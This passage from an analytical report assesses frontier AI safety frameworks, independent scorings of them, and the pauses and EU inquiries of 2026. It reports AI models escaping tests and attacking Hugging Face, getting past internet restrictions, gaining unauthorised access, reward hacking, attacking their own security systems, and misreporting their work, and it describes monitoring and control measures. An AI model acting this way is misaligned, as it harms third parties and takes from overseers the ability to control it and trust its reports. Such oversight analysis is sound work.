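As a signatory to the Code, Anthropic has committed to proceed only if it judges a model's risks acceptable, but its voluntary policy allows it to go ahead in a close race and explain why. Anthropic could reconcile the two by including rivals' behaviour in its test of acceptable risk, since the Code lets each company write its own test. However, Commitment 5 refers to risks "stemming from the model", which suggests that only the model's own risk counts. The AI Office would have a good case against a company that called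 a high risk acceptable because its competitors' risks were just as high.

When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it praised the Californian law for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their safety commitments. Two months later, it publicly dropped a promise from its own voluntary policy, to which the law's penalties probably do not apply.

### What only the regulators see

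California lets companies redact their published frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains that they must describe the nature of each redaction and keep the full text for five years. Readers therefore know when something is missing. A summary written for the EU has no such markings, so readers of OpenAI's summary cannot tell whether it omits a safeguard because the company considers it secret or because the company has not chosen one.

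OpenAI documents its assessment of each model in a report that also serves as its transparency report in California, and it publishes details in the system cards released with new models. The public documents do not include the performance levels that indicate a new tier, the size of the safety margins or OpenAI's full reasons for accepting a risk.

Anthropic's system cards apply both the compliance framework and the voluntary policy. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said it had tested the models' overall risk in areas covered by both. Its voluntary risk reports probably reveal more. Williams and Freund consider them broadly similar in content to the quarterly reports on catastrophic risk that California requires and the model reports that signatories give the AI Office. If so, Anthropic publishes, with redactions, much of what other developers could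 show only to officials.

The Frontier Model Forum's warning about helping attackers justifies keeping some of this private, but not withholding the list of safeguards for each tier. METR's template shows that a company can say it will check customers' identities or reach a certain level of security without exposing how its defences work. An estimate of when a model will reach the next tier would not help an attacker much either, though it could be commercially sensitive.

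OpenAI has promised to assess its framework at least once a year and to publish material changes, with its reasons, within 30 days. It will also present them to the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees systemic risk in the EU. The changelog could therefore show a rewritten tier description, but OpenAI could raise the score a model must reach before the company considers that tier without changing the published text.

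## How independent assessors scored the responses

Outsiders cannot see everything a company gives its regulators, but two organisations have graded what the companies publish. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, gives the more detailed scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Future of Life Institute, which had lobbied for the Code to require outside testing, publishes letter grades twice a year and has compared company documents with the Code's measures. METR has described and compared twelve frameworks without grading them.

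### SaferAI's method

SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, divided into four groups that count equally: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. The criteria come from an earlier paper, co-written by three of the same researchers, that adapted practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. On each criterion, a framework received one of seven scores between 0 and 100 per cent. A phrase like "we may consider" earned less than a firm promise. Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency. SaferAI published the quotations and reasons behind all 780 scores, so companies can dispute each one.

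To get full marks on acceptable risk, a company would have to state the maximum risk it will accept, giving both a probability and a severity. SaferAI's example is a chance of less than 1 per cent a year of causing more than $500 million in damage. The company would choose a measurable sign of danger, such as a test score, and pair it with a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses. It would have to show that safeguards meeting that standard keep the risk below its limit, and stop work if it could not meet the standard.

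SaferAI treats risk as acceptable once safeguards bring it below a set limit, so a framework could score well without promising to reduce risk any further. SaferAI calls its benchmark aspirational. It chose to hold a young field to the standards of industries with decades of practice, and says low scores may be natural.

### Scores on acceptable risk

The overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 per cent for Anthropic. The table gives the results for the seven large developers and for G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The last row combines the best score any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion.

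| Framework | Overall | Analysing and evaluating risks | Safeguards | Identifying risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 21% | 41% | 26% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 38% | 32% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% | 24% | 17% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 20% | 23% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 27% | 22% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 28% | 7% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 23% | 11% | 21% |
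| xAI | 16% | 21% | 5% | 22% | 16% |
| Median of the twelve | 18% | 17% | 21% | 16% | 20% |
| Best practice combined | 54% | 39% | 54% | 47% | 75% |

The column on analysing and evaluating risks covers capability thresholds as well as acceptable risk. Scores for setting a risk tolerance alone were even lower, at 22 per cent for Meta, 16 for OpenAI, 13 for xAI and below 10 for the rest. Meta scored highest because it listed, for each danger, the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from automated scams. No company got more than 10 per cent for combining probability with severity. OpenAI got 10 per cent for defining severe harm in terms of deaths and dollar losses, but it did not say what probability of such harm it would accept.

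SaferAI reports that no company sets a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. But xAI's limit of fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries looks like such a standard, since xAI applies it to the risk left after safeguards. SaferAI may have counted it as a measure of danger instead. The Future of Life Institute treated the limit as a numerical threshold and made a better criticism, that xAI had not connected it to any threat scenario or particular safeguard.

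### Scores on safeguards

Companies described security much more precisely than other safeguards. Amazon scored 74 per cent on security for a description of nearly three pages of how it protects its models, including the encryption standards it uses. Microsoft scored 49 per cent, Anthropic and OpenAI 40, and xAI zero. For safeguards against misuse, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the highest score, 40 per cent, and no company got more than 25 per cent for evidence that these safeguards meet their standard. Safeguards against loss of control scored lowest, with a median of 6 per cent, because companies mostly described research they intended to do.

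SaferAI's scores measure how far outsiders could hold a company to its commitments. They provide little evidence of whether its safeguards are state-of-the-art, so Amazon's high score does not mean that it has the best security. SaferAI acknowledges that its criteria check whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is a good one. A company could earn marks for having a capability threshold even if the threshold were too high to catch a dangerous model. A company that published a very lax limit on risk could earn the same marks on tolerance as one that published a strict limit.

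Small differences in the totals mean little. If the 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one from 25 to 50 per cent would add about 0.4 points to the total. Two or three such changes would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, or Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. OpenAI would also lead if governance did not count.

### The best practice found anywhere

A company that adopted the best practice on every criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. SaferAI takes this as a sign that companies could do much better now. The gap is widest for governance, where the best practices together score 75 per cent and the median is 20. Board risk committees and internal audit are long established in other industries, so SaferAI suggests that AI companies have simply not adopted them. For risk analysis and evaluation, even the best practices together score only 39 per cent, which may mean that nobody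 has yet developed good methods.

That interpretation partly supports the companies' complaint that the science is immature. But companies got some of their lowest scores for steps that don't require a better way to measure risk, such as consulting the public or publishing their reasoning. The best score for seeking outside guidance on how much risk to accept was Google DeepMind's 10 per cent, and almost all companies scored zero for justifying departures from industry norms.

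The combined score has its own weakness, because 16 of the 65 best scores came from outside the five companies that SaferAI considers the frontier: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. A company with less capable models can promise strict measures more easily, because it is less likely to need them.

SaferAI's researchers disclose in a footnote that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework. G42 scored 90 per cent for having a management committee on AI risk, while the next-best company, Meta, scored 25. It also scored 90 per cent for annual external audits. SaferAI's involvement could therefore have raised the combined score as well as G42's own. There is no sign that the scorers favoured G42, but a framework written with SaferAI's help would be likely to fit SaferAI's criteria. G42 ranks third overall, but would rank fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind, if the governance criteria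 were left out.

### Company documents beside the Code

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute prepared sheets comparing eight companies' documents with the Code's measures. The sheets contained no scores and served as evidence for a panel of reviewers.

The Institute says in its summary of Measure 4.1 that signatories will set "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk", but the Code asks for measurable tiers of capability. A company could define those tiers without setting a measurable limit on risk, so a gap in the sheet is not necessarily a breach of the Code.

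The sheet is more useful for showing which companies explained their thresholds. Anthropic said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for weapons and shared its list of worrying capabilities only with selected organisations. OpenAI had not explained how it defined its thresholds. Google DeepMind referred to "ongoing analysis" without giving details. Meta withheld details of how someone could carry out each threat scenario, citing security. The missing explanations matter more than the missing numbers because Measure 4.1 requires companies to justify their approach. But signatories could have given their reasons to the AI Office privately.

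Under Measure 4.2, the Future of Life Institute compared how companies decide whether to go ahead with a model. It found that xAI's framework does not define how the company makes that decision, and allows that a model's benefits may outweigh the risk identified by a benchmark. xAI, the only company with a numerical test, can therefore release a model that fails that test.

The same sheet lists three internal councils that review Google DeepMind's safety plans. The list comes from version 2.0 of the framework, although version 3.0 was already in force. SaferAI lowered Google DeepMind's score because version 3.0 had replaced the councils' names with "appropriate governance function". The Institute labelled the older version, but a reader who missed the label would think Google DeepMind's current rules were more specific than they were.

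### Grades in 2025 and 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight companies in six areas, including safety frameworks. The 2026 edition added Mistral and used evidence up to 3 June. Seven specialists in AI and its governance reviewed that evidence, each grading the areas they knew. The index sets no fixed weights within an area and averages the reviewers' grades.

The index's own reviewers grade the safety frameworks, but they use SaferAI's indicators and draw on its evidence. Agreement between the index and SaferAI about a framework is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments.

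| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Documents listed in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Policy version 2.2; then version 3.2 and the compliance framework |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | Preparedness Framework version 2 both times |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | Version 3.0; then version 3.1 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Version 1.1; then also the Advanced AI Scaling Framework |
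| xAI | D+ | D | Framework of August 2025 both times |

xAI's grade fell although its document had not changed. The panel had gained a member, and reviewers may expect more of a framework as models improve. Either way, a fall of one step is weak evidence that a company has become worse. Small differences can also look larger as letters. OpenAI's overall score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28, but its overall grade in the table went from C+ to C.

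Anthropic's grade rose even though the reviewers condemned it in the same edition for dropping its promise to pause. One reviewer wrote that its retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The most likely explanation for the higher grade is that the 2026 evidence included Anthropic's compliance framework, which SaferAI had left out because it considered version 2.2 of the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

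According to the Future of Life Institute, the compliance framework sets two tiers for each of four kinds of risk, including harmful manipulation, for which OpenAI sets no tiers. Under the framework, whether a risk is acceptable "depends on the scale and probability of harm", but the Institute's summary gives no acceptable probability. The reviewers credited Anthropic's policy for its outside reviews.

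OpenAI published its own document for regulators on 28 May, six days before the cut-off, but the sheets list only the older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's C+ therefore probably does not reflect that document, which is the company's most direct answer to Measure 4.1.

Meta's improvement seems to reflect real changes. Its new framework keeps the moderate, high and critical risk levels but, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary, widens the critical level to include models whose continued development could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario. Version 1.1 applied that level only to models that would uniquely enable one. The new framework also uses numerical benchmark thresholds to classify cyber risk, but Meta discloses none for chemical and biological weapons.

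The panel's harshest finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable alternative in place. The clearest case is Anthropic, which removed its commitment outright. For OpenAI, the reviewers cited a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if rivals have weaker ones. That clause dates from April 2025, so it was already in the document they graded in December.

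Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". The frameworks don't go that far, since Anthropic must explain a decision to go ahead and OpenAI may weaken its safeguards only under set conditions.

### Where the assessors agree and differ

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute agree that companies rarely define acceptable risk in measurable terms. Both rank Anthropic and OpenAI highest and criticise Google DeepMind's account of who makes decisions. SaferAI gave Google DeepMind 12 per cent for governance. In July 2026, after the company had added a governance section, the Future of Life Institute still found it unclear which internal body could stop a release independently of the executives.

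The assessors differ most over Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI scored the two frameworks almost equally, while the December 2025 index gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. SaferAI attributes such differences to other assessors' use of wider evidence, such as safety research and the reports that companies publish with their models. This could explain the index's overall grades, but the C+ and D+ cover only the frameworks and are based on SaferAI's own indicators. The index's reviewers probably gave more weight to Google DeepMind's security levels and less to Meta's detailed threat scenarios. By July 2026 the difference between the two companies' grades had shrunk to one step.

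Absolute scores from different assessors are not comparable. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored companies' safety policies against a list of best practices and gave Anthropic 82 per cent and Amazon 58. SaferAI later gave them 34 and 18. Anthropic scored higher than Amazon both times, but its two scores give very different impressions of how well it was doing.

### Documents, conduct and replies

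A framework's score may not show whether the developer kept its promises. SaferAI notes that xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, a report on the model and its test results, although xAI's framework included a promise to share results. An earlier draft of the framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's cyber thresholds, and the final version, published the next month, left the thresholds out. The timing does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but a duty to set limits in advance should prevent this kind of change. Anyone who scored only the final text would not see it.

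Assessors can also miss good practice that a developer has not made public. Mistral got an F for safety frameworks in 2026 because it had not published one, although it has signed the Code and may have given a framework to the AI Office. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the grades do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

Scores also go out of date quickly. Anthropic's framework scored highest in SaferAI's study, but the company replaced it before the revised paper appeared in 2026. The researchers noted the change but did not rescore the company. SaferAI updated its online ratings that July.

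Companies can add to the index's evidence by answering a survey. Five of eight did so for the 2025 edition, according to Fortune (2025), and five of nine did in 2026. The 2026 respondents were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. xAI answered in 2025 but not in 2026. The Future of Life Institute sent out the 2026 survey in April, before the reviewers began grading in June, so the answers are not replies to the grades. Google DeepMind and Meta both revised their frameworks between the two editions, but by then laws in California and the EU had given them stronger reasons to do so than a low grade.

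## What companies did in 2026 when their own limits applied

Grades for safety frameworks measure what companies have written down and can't predict whether a company will follow its rules when doing so would delay a valuable model. In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model because of a threshold in its own Preparedness Framework. This may have been the first public example of a frontier developer slowing a model specifically over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

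### Astra and the Critical threshold

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, then still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

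OpenAI clearly acted because of the threshold. It had reached its conclusion the night before the announcement, after a few days of test results. It acted on doubt, without waiting for proof, as it had promised in its May document for regulators. The framework's clause on Critical models also applies during development, and OpenAI did slow development.

The clause did not cover the models that had already caused harm, because Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. Capability thresholds depend on the company's estimate of what a model can do.

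### The pauses and the price of monitoring

OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the July incident, it had stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

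OpenAI gave both the incident and the Astra finding as reasons for slowing down, but on 1 September it linked the two-week pause to the incident. It had restarted the large run on 28 August, three weeks after the Astra finding, and publicly explained that the new safety and security requirements were in place.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that developers should give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That seems right, and it means the length of a pause is a poor measure of its worth. To judge a pause, outsiders would need to know the standard for restarting, but OpenAI described its new controls without giving a measurable standard.

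The new monitoring was the most expensive change for which OpenAI gave a figure. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The extra computing that OpenAI's monitoring requires, reported as roughly 20 per cent, is a share of the inference computing it monitors, meaning the computing used to run a model rather than update it. The Next Web overstated this by calling it "a fifth of the machine". If half of a training run's computing is inference, monitoring all of that inference would add about 10 per cent to the run's computing. OpenAI also said the 20 per cent figure varied a lot between workloads.

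OpenAI applied the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship. It had rated Sol High, not Critical, so it was now doing more during development than its framework's rule for Critical models required. The incident therefore seems to have changed OpenAI's practice for more models than the threshold did.

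Under ALARP, a developer would have a harder time calling such monitoring impracticable when a competitor is already paying for it. HSE would still want to evaluate the practice first, whereas a state-of-the-art rule might require it at once. OpenAI says its tests after the July incident led it to believe that the safeguards on its released models would have prevented it. Because OpenAI had already developed those safeguards, it would have had difficulty arguing that using them in a dangerous test was grossly disproportionate.

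OpenAI announced the rewrite of its framework in the same post. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that the company stressed the new measures were part of a broader tightening as models grew more capable, not simply a reaction to the breach. Both explanations could be true, since OpenAI had already been monitoring its staff's use of frontier models and its frontier reinforcement-learning runs, but it did not require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools at Sol's level or above until after the breach.

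### The restricted release

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and judged that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to extend them later to security professionals through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive work.

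OpenAI supported its judgement with some test results. When it tested attempts to get around the models' refusals on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. In tests where a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task, Sol tried to do so 56 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

These are large improvements, but they don't establish that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI did not publish in advance the refusal rate Astra had to reach, so outsiders can see that the safeguard improved but not whether it was good enough. Refusals are also only one safeguard, alongside filters and account monitoring. If a model made no attempts in 100 temptation tests, for example, its true rate of attempts could still be 3 per cent.

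OpenAI warned that the release's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Its willingness to accept this drawback suggests that it cared about more than sales.

The test was qualitative, so the result depended heavily on the people applying it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July, which the company described as streamlining. Axios reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, had also left by mid-August. A framework that leaves so much to judgement provides less continuity when staff change, though the departures don't show that the Astra decision was wrong.

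### The model OpenAI did not release

In late September, OpenAI abandoned the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, gave the reasons in a *Wall Street Journal* interview, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also pressed ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

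Internal tests of the model's behaviour prompted this decision, not an incident or a newly crossed capability threshold. The framework may still have played a part, because OpenAI had said that safeguards for a model with Astra's cyber abilities must also guard against the model's own unauthorised actions. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had cited Astra's tendency to stay within its authorised scope as a reason for confidence, but GPT-6.1 Astra had got worse at this.

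Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that the decision was in the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. A company with no safety framework might also have shelved an assistant that misreports its work, simply because it is a bad product. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than the Astra slowdown, although OpenAI gave up more by dropping a release just after Anthropic had launched a strong competitor. OpenAI planned to keep training from the same base model, so it dropped one version rather than the whole line.

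The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. Jain's company treated that as a separate case. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI later cited the pause as an example of having to choose safety over competitive advantage without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. In its August and September posts on Astra, OpenAI did not cite rivals' weaker safeguards as a reason to relax its own, though its framework would have allowed that argument.

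### Anthropic and Meta

In February, Anthropic removed its promise to pause, but it paused parts of its work several times in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes two pauses that followed incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company suspended outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own cyber evaluations. For several weeks, it also suspended higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models train. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company wanted time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen the closed environments in which it runs models.

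By the end of August, both kinds of evaluation and most of the reinforcement learning had resumed. Outside evaluators first had to agree to practices such as running tests without internet access by default and checking the isolation before every evaluation.

OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face incident prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases of its own and to tighten its controls. The marginal-risk clauses, by contrast, allow a developer to loosen its controls in response to what another developer does.

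Anthropic made some of its earlier decisions without a public incident prompting them. In February, it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after finding signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing the task properly. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It found problems in more than 10 per cent and reinstated those only after fixing them.

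To see what such checks prevent, Anthropic trained a model on 80 flawed environments. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while the company's released models did not behave as badly. Companies rarely publish evidence of how well a safeguard works, and this experiment provides some, though Anthropic both built the test and judged the result. The checks also missed problems, and reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed.

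Anthropic's voluntary policy did not require these pauses, since it commits the company to delay in only two situations involving highly capable models and rivals. The pauses were partial and fairly short, but they show that a company may stop without having promised to. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said it had decided on its six-week delay in November independently of any security incident.

Much less information is available about Meta. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that in mid-September Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, cited the delay of a Muse model over safety and security while implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Meta had disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company's mistake, according to an article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted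 Lieu (2026), a Democratic congressman. That incident may have prompted the delay, but a test result or a capability threshold in Meta's own framework could also have done so. The voluntary delay also helped Zuckerberg's case that companies could manage without a general slowdown.

| Made public in 2026 | Step | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | Critical threshold |
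| 18 August | OpenAI's two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | Incident |
| 31 August | Anthropic's month-long freeze in April | Faults found in training environments |
| 31 August | Anthropic suspends some evaluations and training | Incidents |
| 1 September | OpenAI restricts Astra's cyber abilities | Critical threshold |
| September | Meta delays a Muse model | Unspecified safety and security concerns |
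| September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Incident |
| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Tests of the model's behaviour |
| November | Anthropic delays early training by six weeks | Not an incident, by its own account |

Only the two Astra decisions followed from a capability threshold in a published framework. None of the companies said outside pressure had triggered a step, but they faced plenty of it. American lawmakers were preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, and some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees had signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of development. This pressure gave companies reason to show that they could restrain themselves, and without it the steps might have been smaller or less public.

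### Who has to prove that training is safe

On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documentation, ideally full safety cases, before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Its initial guidelines covered technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation. Feakins and colleagues describe safety cases as arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy, whereas OpenAI would apply them during training.

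It would also change who bears the burden of proof. Under a capability threshold, training normally continues unless tests suggest that the model has reached a dangerous level. If the results are ambiguous halfway through a run, the company can call them inconclusive and carry on, unless it follows a rule like OpenAI's of treating doubt as a positive result. With a safety case, the developer has to explain why continuing is acceptably safe, and ambiguous results weaken its argument. ALARP also puts the burden on the developer.

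The proposal does not say to whom developers must prove it. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release. It also believed that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. But OpenAI conducts the reviews itself, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's proposals at the end of November did not settle how to enforce shared limits or what governments should do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to thezvi. That body could review safety cases from outside, though its founders would be the companies under review.

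Thezvi thought that full implementation would put the industry far ahead of current practice, but was unsure that it would be enough. One reason for doubt is that a safety case has to argue that some standard is met, and OpenAI has not stated how much risk is acceptable. Another is that the evidence may be poor. A safety case written by Anthropic before its incidents would presumably have relied on the audits that failed to warn the company. OpenAI acknowledges that new abilities appear at each level, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

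A written argument would still be better than what OpenAI published about restarting its large run in August. With one, outsiders could have asked which results from the smaller runs justified restarting, and what result would have kept the run on hold.

### Decisions that outsiders cannot see

The record consists almost entirely of what companies chose to announce. Anthropic disclosed its February rollback after six months and its April freeze after four, in a post about the summer's incidents. Without those incidents, it might never have disclosed either. Other developers may have stopped training runs without saying so, or noticed similar problems and continued.

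Companies are also more likely to disclose cases where a limit applied. A company that concludes its model falls just short of a threshold has no pause to announce, even if it interpreted ambiguous results generously. Companies get good publicity for restraint, while their decisions to proceed despite staff objections usually become public only if someone leaks them.

Even an announced delay is difficult to measure, because outsiders don't know when the company would otherwise have released the model. OpenAI had set no launch date for Astra, The Next Web noted in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*. The model came out 27 days after the warning, but the delay could have been four weeks or a few days. A company may also be glad to pause a run when it needs the computing power elsewhere.

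### The Commission's first use of its powers

The European Commission can require answers to some of these questions. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The maximum fine for inadequate safeguards is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, as reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). A company with €20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to €600 million, far more than California's $1 million per violation.

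The Commission began by asking AI companies for information, and in early October it confirmed that it had sent requests to more than 30 of them. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms. The safety questions covered security, outside testing of models and monitoring after release. OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews.

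On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies a second set of questions. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen disclosed this in Lisbon three days later. She said the companies had been reporting incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

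In its second set of questions, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions bear directly on Measure 4.1 of the Code, because a company that relied on monitoring to judge a risk acceptable would have to reconsider if monitoring got worse.

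The Commission had probably not opened a formal investigation when Virkkunen commented, although several news outlets called this an investigation. She described information requests as the usual first step and investigations as a further possibility. On 24 November, Uuk's newsletter still described the Commission as gathering information.

The AI Act may not cover all of the conduct in question. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models already on the market, and the models involved in the incidents were still being tested. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that, according to a Commission official, the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. On that reading, the Act would begin to apply to an unreleased model only after its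 containment had failed. That would be too late to require proper containment, which would have been the most useful duty.

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, which commits them to continue developing a model only if its risks are acceptable. The AI Office could ask how they made that judgement before the tests. But the Code is a way of showing compliance with the Act, so it would be hard to use the Code to extend the Act to conduct that a court found to be outside the Act.

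Virkkunen has also described the rules more strictly than the companies do. She told ECO that the Act requires outside experts to test very capable models, although Recital 114 allows internal or external testing. She told the German news agency dpa that if a company calls its system very dangerous, it should not put it on the market. OpenAI would answer that Astra's abilities are dangerous but that the risk left after its safeguards is not. Regulators need to allow for that distinction, because a company that expected a ban whenever it declared a model Critical would have a strong reason never to declare one.

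Civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell have written an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to follow the information requests with its other powers, from evaluating models itself to imposing fines and removing models from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and called for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Without that capacity, the AI Office could obtain OpenAI's reasons for judging Astra's safeguards sufficient but be unable to repeat the tests behind them.
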